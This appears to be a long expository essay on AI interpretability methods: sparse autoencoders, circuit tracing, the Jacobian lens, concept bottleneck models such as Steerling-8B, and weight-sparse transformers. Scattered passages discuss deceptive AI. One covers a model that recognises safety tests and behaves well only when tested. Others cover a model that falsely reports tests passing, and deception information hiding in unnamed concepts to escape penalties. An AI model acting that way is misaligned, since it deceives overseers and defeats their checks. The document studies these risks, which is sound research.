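A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to separate the features that superposition packs into shared units. It is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose weights they leave alone. The first half, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero. The second half, the decoder, gives each of these numbers a direction and adds the directions up to rebuild the activations as x̂. In the standard version, training lowers

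(squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the numbers in z).

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards using few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare the result to a microscope in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026). This method has revealed many thousands of features, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states.

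The loss used to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) does not include the model's output. A feature can therefore help reconstruct the activations without being something the model uses in its computation, so SAEs can fail agreement.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also may not find the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and built each example from about 20 of them. Then they trained four types of SAE with the right number of features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them among the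 most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, the fourth type recovered 99.9 per cent, but one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200.

This is a problem for finding rare dangers, because a feature that is seldom active contributes little to the average error. The simulation also assumes that activations are sums of sparse, independent features, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would be harder.

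For real language models nobody has a list of true features, so they ran a different test. They crippled SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, by forcing parts of them to stay random, and compared them with normally trained ones:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How accurately a language model can predict, from a feature's description, which texts activate it | 0.90 | 0.87 |
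| How well a single feature detects a concept such as the language of a text | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How cleanly an edit changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If a half-random SAE scores this well, a good score doesn't show that an SAE has captured how the model works. Older methods have failed similar checks. In a 2020 study, saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced whole layers of the model with random values.

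The comparison is less damaging than the table suggests, because the best-performing baseline is only partly random. Its directions start at random but can move during training, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. (A similarity of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.) Within that limit, a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to its start. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves plenty of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation fell to 0.58, and the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Only the detection of concepts stayed level with the trained SAE. They describe their results as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, and don't reject SAEs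 as such.

### Tracing circuits

Circuit tracing starts with interventions rather than using them to check a finding afterwards. Researchers choose a behaviour and alter parts of the network one at a time. The parts whose alteration disturbs the behaviour form the circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, distinguish two ways of doing this. One is to find a small part of the network that reproduces the behaviour on its own, then work out what its units compute. The other is to guess the algorithm first, then look for units that could hold its intermediate results.

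To check a guess that certain units represent a value in an algorithm, a researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies those units' activations from one run into the other. If the guess is right, the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output would if the corresponding value were swapped. Copying activations disturbs the network less than setting the units to zero, because the network does produce each copied value, although the combination may be new.

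Méloux and colleagues asked whether explanations that pass such tests are unique. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every circuit. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates such as AND and OR. They also tried starting from two algorithms for XOR, and found 159 perfect matches between these and the network's units. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

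A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose two hidden units both hold the sum a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2. If we call the first unit "on" when the sum is at least 1, it computes OR. If we call the second "on" only when the sum is 2, it computes AND. XOR is then 1 exactly when the two labels differ. But we could just as well call the first unit AND and the second OR, and this account would also fit every input. Both accounts are worse than simply saying that each unit holds the sum. Some of the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore come from treating units with many possible values as gates with only two.

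Duplication can also produce several perfect circuits. If a network computes the same thing twice and averages the results, either half works alone. An explanation that credits only the left half passes, as does one that credits only the right, but each wrongly implies that deleting the credited half from the complete network would remove the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must also give a causal reason for every part it leaves out.

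Their networks are tiny, and a network that does more may allow fewer alternative explanations. When they trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Tracing circuits in large models takes a lot of work. Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They found a group of components that seemed responsible for the model's performance on it, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly.

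### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects more generally to explaining opaque models. She defines an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, it would equal the original and people could use it instead, so an explanation that they need alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

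A model that imitates another model's results very well may still reach them differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear and may use only factors like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

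This is a strong argument against explanations that imitate a model, but causal methods don't produce imitations. "Deleting the third unit never changes the score" is a statement about the lender's network itself, and it is true without exception even though nobody could use it in place of the network. A complete and exact explanation can also be much easier to read than the model. The network from the first section computes 2s + d from the sum s and difference d of its inputs a and b, and 3a + b explains it exactly. Rudin grants that a model with a perfectly faithful explanation was interpretable all along. That may be so, but someone still had to examine the finished network to find out.

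Her objection applies again to large models, because people can establish only partial causal claims about them. Gao and colleagues say that interventions explain individual components more faithfully, but that the results are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Safety often requires a claim about the whole. Even an accurate account of a thousand of a model's features can't rule out that the model does something terrible in response to a rare phrase, because the phrase may activate something else.

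### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic published striking evidence that ordinary language models have some readable structure. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, at the current token and all later ones, and average this over a thousand texts. This gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction in that layer. A direction is strongly active when the model is disposed to use that token at some point, even if not immediately.

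When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2, a lens for reading its internal activations showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. Neither word appeared in the output.

They also tested whether these directions affect the model's answers. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby direction at every token, it answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

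To test whether any other representation of rugby would have worked equally well, the researchers recorded the model's activations when it was asked about a concept and split them into two parts. The first part, a few lens directions, accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the second was everything else. When both were scaled to the same strength, swapping the first part succeeded in 59 per cent of trials and swapping the second in 5 per cent.

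Part of this result is built in, as Gurnee and colleagues partly acknowledge, because they chose the directions for their average effect on the words a model produces and then measured their effect on the words it produced. The same directions also matter for silent reasoning, which is more surprising. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex inferences. An outside explainer on Hugging Face, *J-Space*, applies the lens to an openly available model, so others can check at least the basic method.

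The lens could be useful for safety. In one model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". In some safety tests it showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers removed these representations, previously hidden harmful tendencies sometimes appeared. This bears on the problem with premise 2, that a model may behave well only because it is being tested.

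Concluding anything from a word's absence is much riskier, because a model can act on something that the lens doesn't show. In another experiment, the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose verbs correctly, so it was using the tense, but "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked when the events took place. The basic method also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

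### Whether to keep trying

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think trying to explain models through their smallest parts is a mistake. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following molecules, and a modern AI model is also a complex system whose behaviour depends on a huge number of weak interactions. Its weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that nobody would have needed such a large model if a paragraph could capture what it does. A short explanation has to drop the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

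The argument about size is a stronger objection to a short explanation of everything a model does than to short answers to particular questions. Whether the lender's network uses the number of children is a yes-or-no question, and the answer would be just as short if the network had a billion more units, though finding it might take far longer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list a decade of methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, and they consider the returns "roughly nonexistent". They still want researchers to look inside models, but they favour representation engineering. This method looks for patterns across many units that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. It describes models at a different level, but anyone who claims that a pattern represents honesty must still be able to predict what altering it will do.

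In March 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers announced that they would give SAEs a lower priority after disappointing results, which included doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Such decisions reflect an approach called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers judge a method mainly by whether it helps with a concrete task more than simpler methods do, and less by whether it reveals the model's true mechanism. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar position as one response to their own findings. If several incompatible explanations all allow people to predict and control a model, people may not need to choose between them.

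This is sensible for a detector that people can keep testing on the kind of messages it will receive. It is less reassuring when a system enters conditions that nobody could test, which are the cases that motivated the argument for legibility. Two explanations that give the same predictions for every past intervention may give different predictions in those conditions, so it matters which one is true.

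Goodfire replies to the pessimists that the field is young and may have had fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025. It also argues that models are more orderly than their size suggests. Its researchers recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, likewise says that the number of successes is rising fast. But Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will ever be able to explain.

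Even a complete explanation would apply to only one trained model. Since equally accurate models can differ internally, a developer who trains a new version may have to examine it from scratch. Madsen and colleagues would rather choose the terms of the explanation before training.

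## Models that compute with named concepts

Before training a concept bottleneck model, people name the concepts that will be used to explain its answers. Gao and colleagues trace the design to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. The first part of the model turns an input into a list of numbers, one for each concept. The second part predicts the answer using only those numbers.

Suppose such a model judges from a photograph whether a mushroom is poisonous. The first part estimates three features on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second part computes

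score = 2 × white gills + 1 × ring on the stem + 4 × sac at the base − 3.

A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance that the mushroom is poisonous. For one photograph the estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so the score is 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 3 = 0. But the base of this mushroom was underground in the photograph. A forager who digs it up and finds a sac can change the 0.1 to 1 by hand. The score rises to 3.6, which the usual conversion turns into a 97 per cent chance. The correction takes full effect because the second part has no other source of information about the sac.

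Training requires examples labeled with both the correct concepts and the correct answer. The concept loss measures how far the estimated concepts are from their labels, and the prediction loss measures how wrong the answer is. Developers can train the two parts separately or train them together by lowering both losses at once.

### Leakage

When developers train both parts together, the prediction loss also changes the first part and can push extra information into the concept values. Mahinpei and colleagues described this effect, called leakage, in 2021. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable named "sports" that also carries information about gender.

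Suppose a company trains a bottleneck model on past hiring decisions that favoured men. If a CV mentions a sport, the correct label for "sports" is 1. The first part of the model learns to output 0.98 for men who play a sport and 0.94 for women who do. Both values are close to 1, so the concept loss stays low, and anyone who rounds them will find them correct. If the second part multiplies the value by 25, the men get 24.5 points and the women get 23.5.

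An auditor would read that "sports" contributed 23.5 points to a woman's score, which is true. Raising her value to 0.98 would add one point, as expected from the weight of 25. The explanation passes every causal test, but the auditor still can't see the discrimination from it, because the name "sports" describes only part of the information in the number.

To remedy this, Koh and colleagues trained the second part on the correct labels instead of the first part's estimates. In the example, every applicant who plays a sport then has a value of exactly 1, so the second part can't learn to use the gap between 0.98 and 0.94, and training doesn't reward the first part for creating it. The remedy doesn't help when a concept is itself a good clue to gender, as "netball" would be in many countries.

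### The unnamed channel

A strict bottleneck discards everything that isn't on its list of concepts. Two mushrooms with the same gills, ring and sac get the same score, even if one is green and the other brown. Gao and colleagues say this often makes such models less accurate. The problem is worse for language, since predicting the next word depends on grammar, spelling, names and much else that such a list is unlikely to cover.

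Later designs therefore also give the second part a set of unnamed numbers. This restores accuracy but weakens the guarantee that made the forager's correction work. If the unnamed numbers also carry the estimate that there is no sac, they can partly cancel the correction. Developers try to prevent this by penalising overlap between the named and unnamed numbers. CB-LLM, Gao and colleagues' bottleneck language model, uses adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from the unnamed numbers. Even if that works perfectly, the unnamed numbers can still carry information about anything that isn't on the list of concepts.

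Concept embedding models represent each concept with many numbers instead of one. This lets a concept carry nuances, such as the several meanings of a word, but it also leaves more room for leakage.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, around a concept bottleneck with both named and unnamed concepts. To train it, the company needed concept labels for over a trillion tokens of text, far more than people could label by hand. Madsen and colleagues describe Atlas, the system they built to produce these labels.

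They started with 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, usually of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. Mistral-Small, an openly available language model, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk. Software then grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. Mistral-Small rated how coherent each cluster was, and about 17,000 failed. It then gave each remaining cluster a name and a one-sentence description. After merging near-duplicates, the team had about 33,600 concepts. They added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for matters relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732. They then trained a smaller model to assign these labels and ran it on about 11 billion chunks.

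Mistral-Small also did most of the quality control. It rated how relevant concepts were to their chunks on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". Concepts derived from its own tags averaged 3.50, while those assigned by the smaller model, which produced the labels Steerling learned from, averaged 2.94. On small matched samples, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral-Small's, so its ratings don't seem to have been too high.

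A language model can also give a convincing name to a meaningless cluster, and the team tested for this with people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw only a list of words that were unusually common in the chunks with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of responses, were borderline in 27 per cent and were incoherent in 17 per cent. In a second round, eight people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from:

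| Source of the name | Average fit to the words (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a library classification | 2.08 |

So the names are good, at least for this small sample. But the study compared names with words from the training texts and did not involve Steerling, so it can't show that the model's "sports" variable carries only information about sports.

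### The sum behind each word

Steerling's transformer turns the text so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, called h. In an ordinary model, an output head then computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from h, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Steerling has a concept module between the transformer and the output head. It splits h into three lists of the same length:

h = named part + unnamed part + residual.

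Every concept has a direction, which is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and an activation between 0 and 1, which changes with the text. To compute the named part, the model multiplies each named concept's direction by its activation and adds the results. It computes the unnamed part the same way, from 101,196 additional concepts that training found without labels. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active at each token. The residual is what remains of h after subtracting the named and unnamed parts.

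Because the output head only multiplies and adds, a token's score splits into the same parts. Suppose the model is filling the gap in "The players walked onto the ...", and the score for "court" is made up as follows:

| Part | Contribution to "court" |
|---|---|
| Named concept "sports" | 2.1 |
| Named concept "legal proceedings" | 0.8 |
| An unnamed concept | −0.4 |
| Residual | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 |

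If "sports" has an activation of 0.7 and its direction adds 3.0 to the score for "court" at full strength, it contributes 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.1. Removing it lowers the score by 2.1, so a score of 3.0 would fall to 0.9. Anyone can predict this change exactly before running the altered model.

Whether "court" also becomes less likely depends on the other tokens. Suppose the only serious alternative is "pitch", with a score of 2.0. "Court" leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "pitch". If "sports" adds nothing to "pitch", removing the concept makes "pitch" about three times as likely as "court". But if "sports" adds 2.1 to both, removing it leaves the odds unchanged. A concept can therefore add a lot to a token's score without making the token more likely, so users need to compare contributions across tokens.

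The split is also exact only because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. Any model's h can be split exactly in this way, even with directions chosen at random. After the edit, the score for "court" falls to 0.9 only if the residual is kept at 0.5. If the software recalculated the residual, it would rise to 2.6 and the score would still be 3.0.

What gives the sum its value is the training that keeps the residual small and ties the concepts to their names. Besides the ordinary loss for predicting text, Steerling's training uses three others:

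- The concept loss compares the activations with the Atlas labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, so the software combines the activations into the probability that it occurs at least once. Three tokens with activations of 0.5 give 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed part to copy whatever the correct named concepts leave over.
- The independence loss penalises overlap between the named and unnamed parts.

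The software also blanks out some of the residual at random during training, so that the model can't rely on it. To limit leakage, the software starts by feeding in the correct concepts, as Koh and colleagues did, but it gradually replaces them with the model's own estimates, so this protection is gone by the end of training.

The unnamed part is very similar to a sparse autoencoder and may have the same weakness, that an accurate reconstruction doesn't show the features are the right ones.

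Madsen and colleagues say that their design avoids superposition, because every concept has its own direction from the start. Researchers therefore don't have to recover the directions afterwards. But 134,928 directions can't all be at right angles to each other in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many must overlap, and different combinations of concepts can add up to nearly the same h. The concepts that h is attributed to then depend on the labels and losses.

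### How large the residual is

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a score by adding up the sizes of its three parts, ignoring their signs. For "court", the named part is 2.9, the unnamed part 0.4 and the residual 0.5, so the concepts account for 3.3 out of 3.8, or 87 per cent. Steerling's average was 87.6 per cent before it learned to follow instructions and 89.3 per cent afterwards.

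Named and unnamed concepts both count towards this share. If the named part of the score for "court" were 0.4 and the unnamed part 2.9, the share would again be 87 per cent, even though only a small part of the score would come from named concepts. The share therefore shows how little of the score comes from outside the module, but not how much of it a person can understand.

The residual also carries useful information. Leaving it out raises the concepts' share to 100 per cent by definition, but when the team tried this, the model became so much less capable that they put the residual back.

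### Tracing an output to the prompt and to the training data

Steerling is a diffusion language model that learns to fill in tokens replaced by a special mask, instead of always predicting the next token. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and can fill the gaps within a block in any order. Because of this training, the mask is a valid stand-in for a missing word.

Steerling's own tool uses a method called integrated gradients to measure how much a word in the prompt mattered. A simpler way would be to mask the word and see how the score changes. Integrated gradients instead moves in small steps from the numbers that represent the mask to those that represent the word, and averages how sensitive the score is along the way. The model seems to have trained only on the states at the two ends of this path, since each position in a training text holds either a word or the mask, never a blend of the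 two. Madsen and colleagues, however, say that it has trained on every state along the path.

A third tool searches the training data for chunks similar to an output. Madsen and colleagues state clearly that this similarity doesn't show that a chunk influenced the output. If Steerling writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the tool may find an encyclopedia article that says the same. Deleting that article before training would probably have changed nothing, because so many other texts contain the fact. Adebayo, Guide Labs' chief executive, writes in his post *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised March 2026) that users can trace which training documents "drove" an output. The paper's more limited claim is more reliable.

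The tool doesn't quite measure similarity as Steerling represents it, either. Madsen and colleagues argue that the results are meaningful by construction if the same encoder both compares texts and feeds the predictions. But a different model made the index of 11 billion chunks, and a small extra network translates Steerling's activations into that model's representations. In a test with chunks from the index itself, the search returned the right chunk among its first ten results 96.8 per cent of the time, which shows that the search works but doesn't establish that the translation is accurate.

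### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability by five conditions. They include the two that they require of any faithful explanation, agreement and validity.

| Condition | What it requires | What Steerling relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The parts that the explanation names belong to the computation of the output | The concept module before the output head |
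| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance | The exact sum |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the altered states | Masking, and later training with altered concepts |
| Interpretation | Each description accurately says what its variable carries | The Atlas labels and the concept loss |
| Coverage | The parts together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | The reconstruction loss and the blanking of the residual |

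Leakage violates the fourth condition but can leave the first three satisfied, as in the hiring example. There is also a trade-off between the fourth and fifth conditions. Steerling's high coverage includes the unnamed concepts, which have no description until somebody examines the trained model and writes one. If only named concepts counted, every variable would have a description, but coverage would be lower.

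The definition applies to particular questions about a model, such as which concepts contributed to a word. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable". A model can therefore be inherently interpretable in their sense even if most of it is opaque.

### Whether the metrics improve with scale

Guide Labs' most surprising claim is that models of this kind become easier to understand as they grow. The evidence consists of four metrics, which had these values after each stage of Steerling's training:

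| Metric | First stage | Second stage | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and unnamed parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of scores from named and unnamed concepts (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between a concept's name and the tokens it favours, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

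The team trained many smaller models with the same concept module. Some were diffusion models like Steerling, and others predicted one token at a time. The computation used to train them varied by a factor of about 30. In both groups, all four metrics improved with more computation.

They then used the trend to predict the values for Steerling, which took about 250 times as much computation as the largest budget. The predictions for its second stage were close for most metrics. The concepts' share of the scores was slightly worse than predicted (0.876 instead of 0.915), and so was the match with names (3.77 instead of 3.87). The overlap was better than predicted (1.55 instead of 2.16), but worse than the 0.62 that a second formula predicted. That formula treats model size and amount of data separately and fits the small models better.

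Steerling's published concept loss of 0.002 can't show that the model detects concepts well, because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. On held-out text, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would also have a loss of about 0.002. This comparison is rough, since the texts used to test Steerling may have had more labels.

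None of the four metrics involves a person trying to understand a model. Mistral-Small rates the match with names, and the other three are pure calculation. The trend suggests that the concept module keeps working as the rest of the model grows, but it is weak evidence that larger models are easier for people to understand.

### Changing what the model writes

If a concept does what its name suggests, strengthening it should change the text accordingly. Guide Labs calls strengthening a concept "steering". As the model generates text, the software adds the concept's direction to the activations in the transformer's later layers.

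At first this didn't work well. Madsen and colleagues tried it with 72 random concepts near the end of the first training stage, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Steering brought out the concept slightly more strongly than asking for it in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the writing quality was much lower (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. The team's explanation was that training had never included such additions, which is the problem the validity condition describes. After they added four short training phases with steering, the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

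So the exact sum wasn't enough to make the model controllable, which took separate training. The sum predicts the next score when everything else stays the same. But steering changes the activations that the transformer's later layers use, and each new word then affects the words that follow.

Suppressing a concept also had effects that nobody would guess from its name. When the researchers subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the direction had been suppressing them. The software now subtracts only the effects that make words more likely.

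Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts reduced harmful outputs from 80 to 29 per cent, a larger effect than further training on 10,000 labelled examples. That would be useful, even though more than a quarter of outputs remained harmful. But harmful content is often easy to recognise from its topic, which may not be true of a wrong aim.

### Whether a named concept could reveal a wrong aim

The concept module makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's weights. Nearly all the rest belongs to the transformer that computes h, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that anyone can read it. The sum for "court" starts from an activation of 0.7 for "sports". Explaining why that activation is 0.7 and not 0.1 requires studying the transformer with the methods that people use on any finished model.

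This matters most when an answer depends on a plan. Suppose a model like Steerling advised the hospital that wanted shorter stays, and recommended sending a sick patient home. The explanation might show large contributions from "hospital discharge" and "recovery". Both would be correct, but neither would show that the model chose the option with the shortest stay. It could have made that choice many layers earlier, where information passes from one word to another without going through the concept module. Users also have to rely on totals for each chunk, because a 500-token answer with up to 160 active concepts per token can have 80,000 contributions.

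The labels also describe what a text is about or how it sounds. An honest newspaper article about fraud should get a label such as "fraud". If someone fraudulently reports that all the tests have passed, the report would probably get labels about software testing, because a labelling model given only the report can't detect that it is false. Training on such labels teaches a model to recognise fraud as a subject, and may teach it that a convincing lie is not fraud. The eight alignment labels have the same limitation, since a language model assigned them from one chunk of text at a time.

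Named concepts are more promising when the fault is that the model uses a concept on the list. If a bank's model rejected mortgage applications partly because of a demographic group, one of the 38 demographic labels might contribute visibly to the word "rejected". An auditor could remove that label and measure the difference. The main danger is leakage, because a concept named after a neighbourhood could also encode the same information.

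A wrong aim might also show up among the unnamed concepts. Adebayo says Guide Labs found several concepts there that nobody had asked for, including British spelling, broken Unicode characters and the word "you" in six languages. People had to identify these after training, so this is still post-hoc interpretability, though with a better starting point. An aim spread across hundreds of unnamed concepts would be much harder to recognise than British spelling.

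Madsen and colleagues suggest that developers could go further and reward a model for using the right concepts when it makes decisions. But if training penalises a concept called "deception", the model can lower the penalty either by deceiving less or by carrying the same information in the unnamed part or the residual. The independence loss wouldn't reliably prevent the second, because it detects only overlap with what the named concepts still carry.

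All these measurements of Steerling come from Guide Labs, which offers the model through a product called Clarity. The company has published the weights and code, so outsiders can run their own tests. In one good test, they would train the model to have a hidden preference, such as favoring one firm's medicines, then show some auditors only the concept contributions and others only the model's answers. If the first group found the preference more often, the named concepts would have revealed a wrong aim.

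## Models with few connections

Steerling's concept module makes the last step of a prediction readable, but the transformer that feeds it stays opaque. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the transformer itself readable by removing nearly all of its connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained models in which most weights are exactly zero. A weight of zero passes nothing on, so anyone tracing a computation can ignore it. Ordinary models, whose weights are almost all nonzero, are called "dense".

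Limiting connections can also change what the units stand for. In the first section's two networks for 3a + b, the plain one needs four connections, because each hidden unit has one going in and one going out. The mixed one needs six, because its sum and difference units each receive both inputs. Both have the same ordinary loss, but a limit of four connections rules out the mixed one.

### Training and pruning

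OpenAI's sparse models have the same general design as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and were trained on Python code written by other language models. Training begins with all connections in place. After every step, the software keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

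A removed connection can return, because the software keeps computing updates for it. Suppose only two of four weights can be nonzero, currently 0.8 and −0.04. If the next update moves one of the zeros to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, the new weight replaces −0.04.

The team deliberately left one part dense, a table that gives, for every pair of tokens, how much the first raises or lowers the score of the second as the next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4 million entries, but anyone can look one up and know what it means. The rest of the network then doesn't have to use its few connections to store common pairs.

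To find out how a model does specific things, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which it has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must work out from a file's name whether the program will read the file or write to it.

They then pruned the model separately for each task. They define a node as a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes, and an edge as a nonzero weight between two nodes. The software gives every node a switch and searches for the circuit that reaches a task loss of 0.15 with the fewest nodes switched on. That loss corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right token. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data, whatever the input.

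The pruned circuit is sufficient by construction, since it does the task while everything else is frozen. To test whether it is also necessary, the researchers froze only the circuit, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python about equally well. Some of this difference comes from measuring circuit size in edges. If ten nodes feed into ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most hardly matter. But when Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple stories and counted nodes instead, the sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

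### Closing a string

The first circuit that OpenAI's team describes has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it closes strings in Python code. A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that it began with.

The first step uses two neurons near the start of the network. One is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign shows the type.

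The second step uses an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The head computes a key and a value for every token so far, and a query for the current one. It multiplies the query by each key, converts the results into proportions that add up to 1, and combines the values in those proportions. Here the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.

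Suppose the query is 1, the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, and the value is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 for the other tokens. The conversion into shares uses exponentials, so the opening mark gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9), or about 94 per cent. The head therefore outputs 0.94 after a double mark and −0.94 after a single mark. A positive output raises the score of a double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of a single closing mark.

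This account treats the query as constant, and the team tested that simplification on ordinary Python as well as on the task. Fixing the query at one value raised the model's average loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing it altogether. Both increases are tiny, but the first is about 18 per cent of the second, so variation in the query matters a little elsewhere, even if it doesn't matter for closing strings. Some of the circuit's nodes also have other meanings outside the task.

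### Counting brackets

A harder task is to finish a list in Python. A simple list ends with one closing square bracket, while a list within a list ends with two, so the model has to track how deeply the brackets are nested.

The sparse model uses an average to determine whether to output two closing brackets, although counting would be the more obvious method. Its circuit first detects opening brackets. An attention head then attends almost equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the average of the detector's values across them. A second head compares this average with a threshold and triggers two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

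Averaging works as long as the lists are similar in length. In a simple version with invented numbers, a nested list has two opening brackets among 10 tokens, an average of 0.2, and a flat list has one, an average of 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model will close it with one bracket instead of two. The model will also wrongly close the flat list with two brackets if a two-token comment before it contains a stray opening bracket, because the average is then 2/12, or about 0.17.

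The researchers predicted both failures from the circuit and then found them in the unpruned model. The errors on long lists also varied with the strength of the averaged signal, as they should if the explanation is correct. These results are better evidence for the explanation than a tidy diagram, because the researchers used it to predict mistakes on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

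Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. They may also average brackets, though other mechanisms could also fail to track a distant bracket. Researchers would have to find the average inside a dense model and change it to distinguish these explanations.

### How much work a circuit takes

The team interpreted three circuits by hand. Each took a researcher about a day, including removing leftover nodes and testing the descriptions by copying activations from one run into another. Before that, the circuits were pruned automatically, with up to 256 attempts for every combination of model and task. The team chose these tasks because their circuits looked simple.

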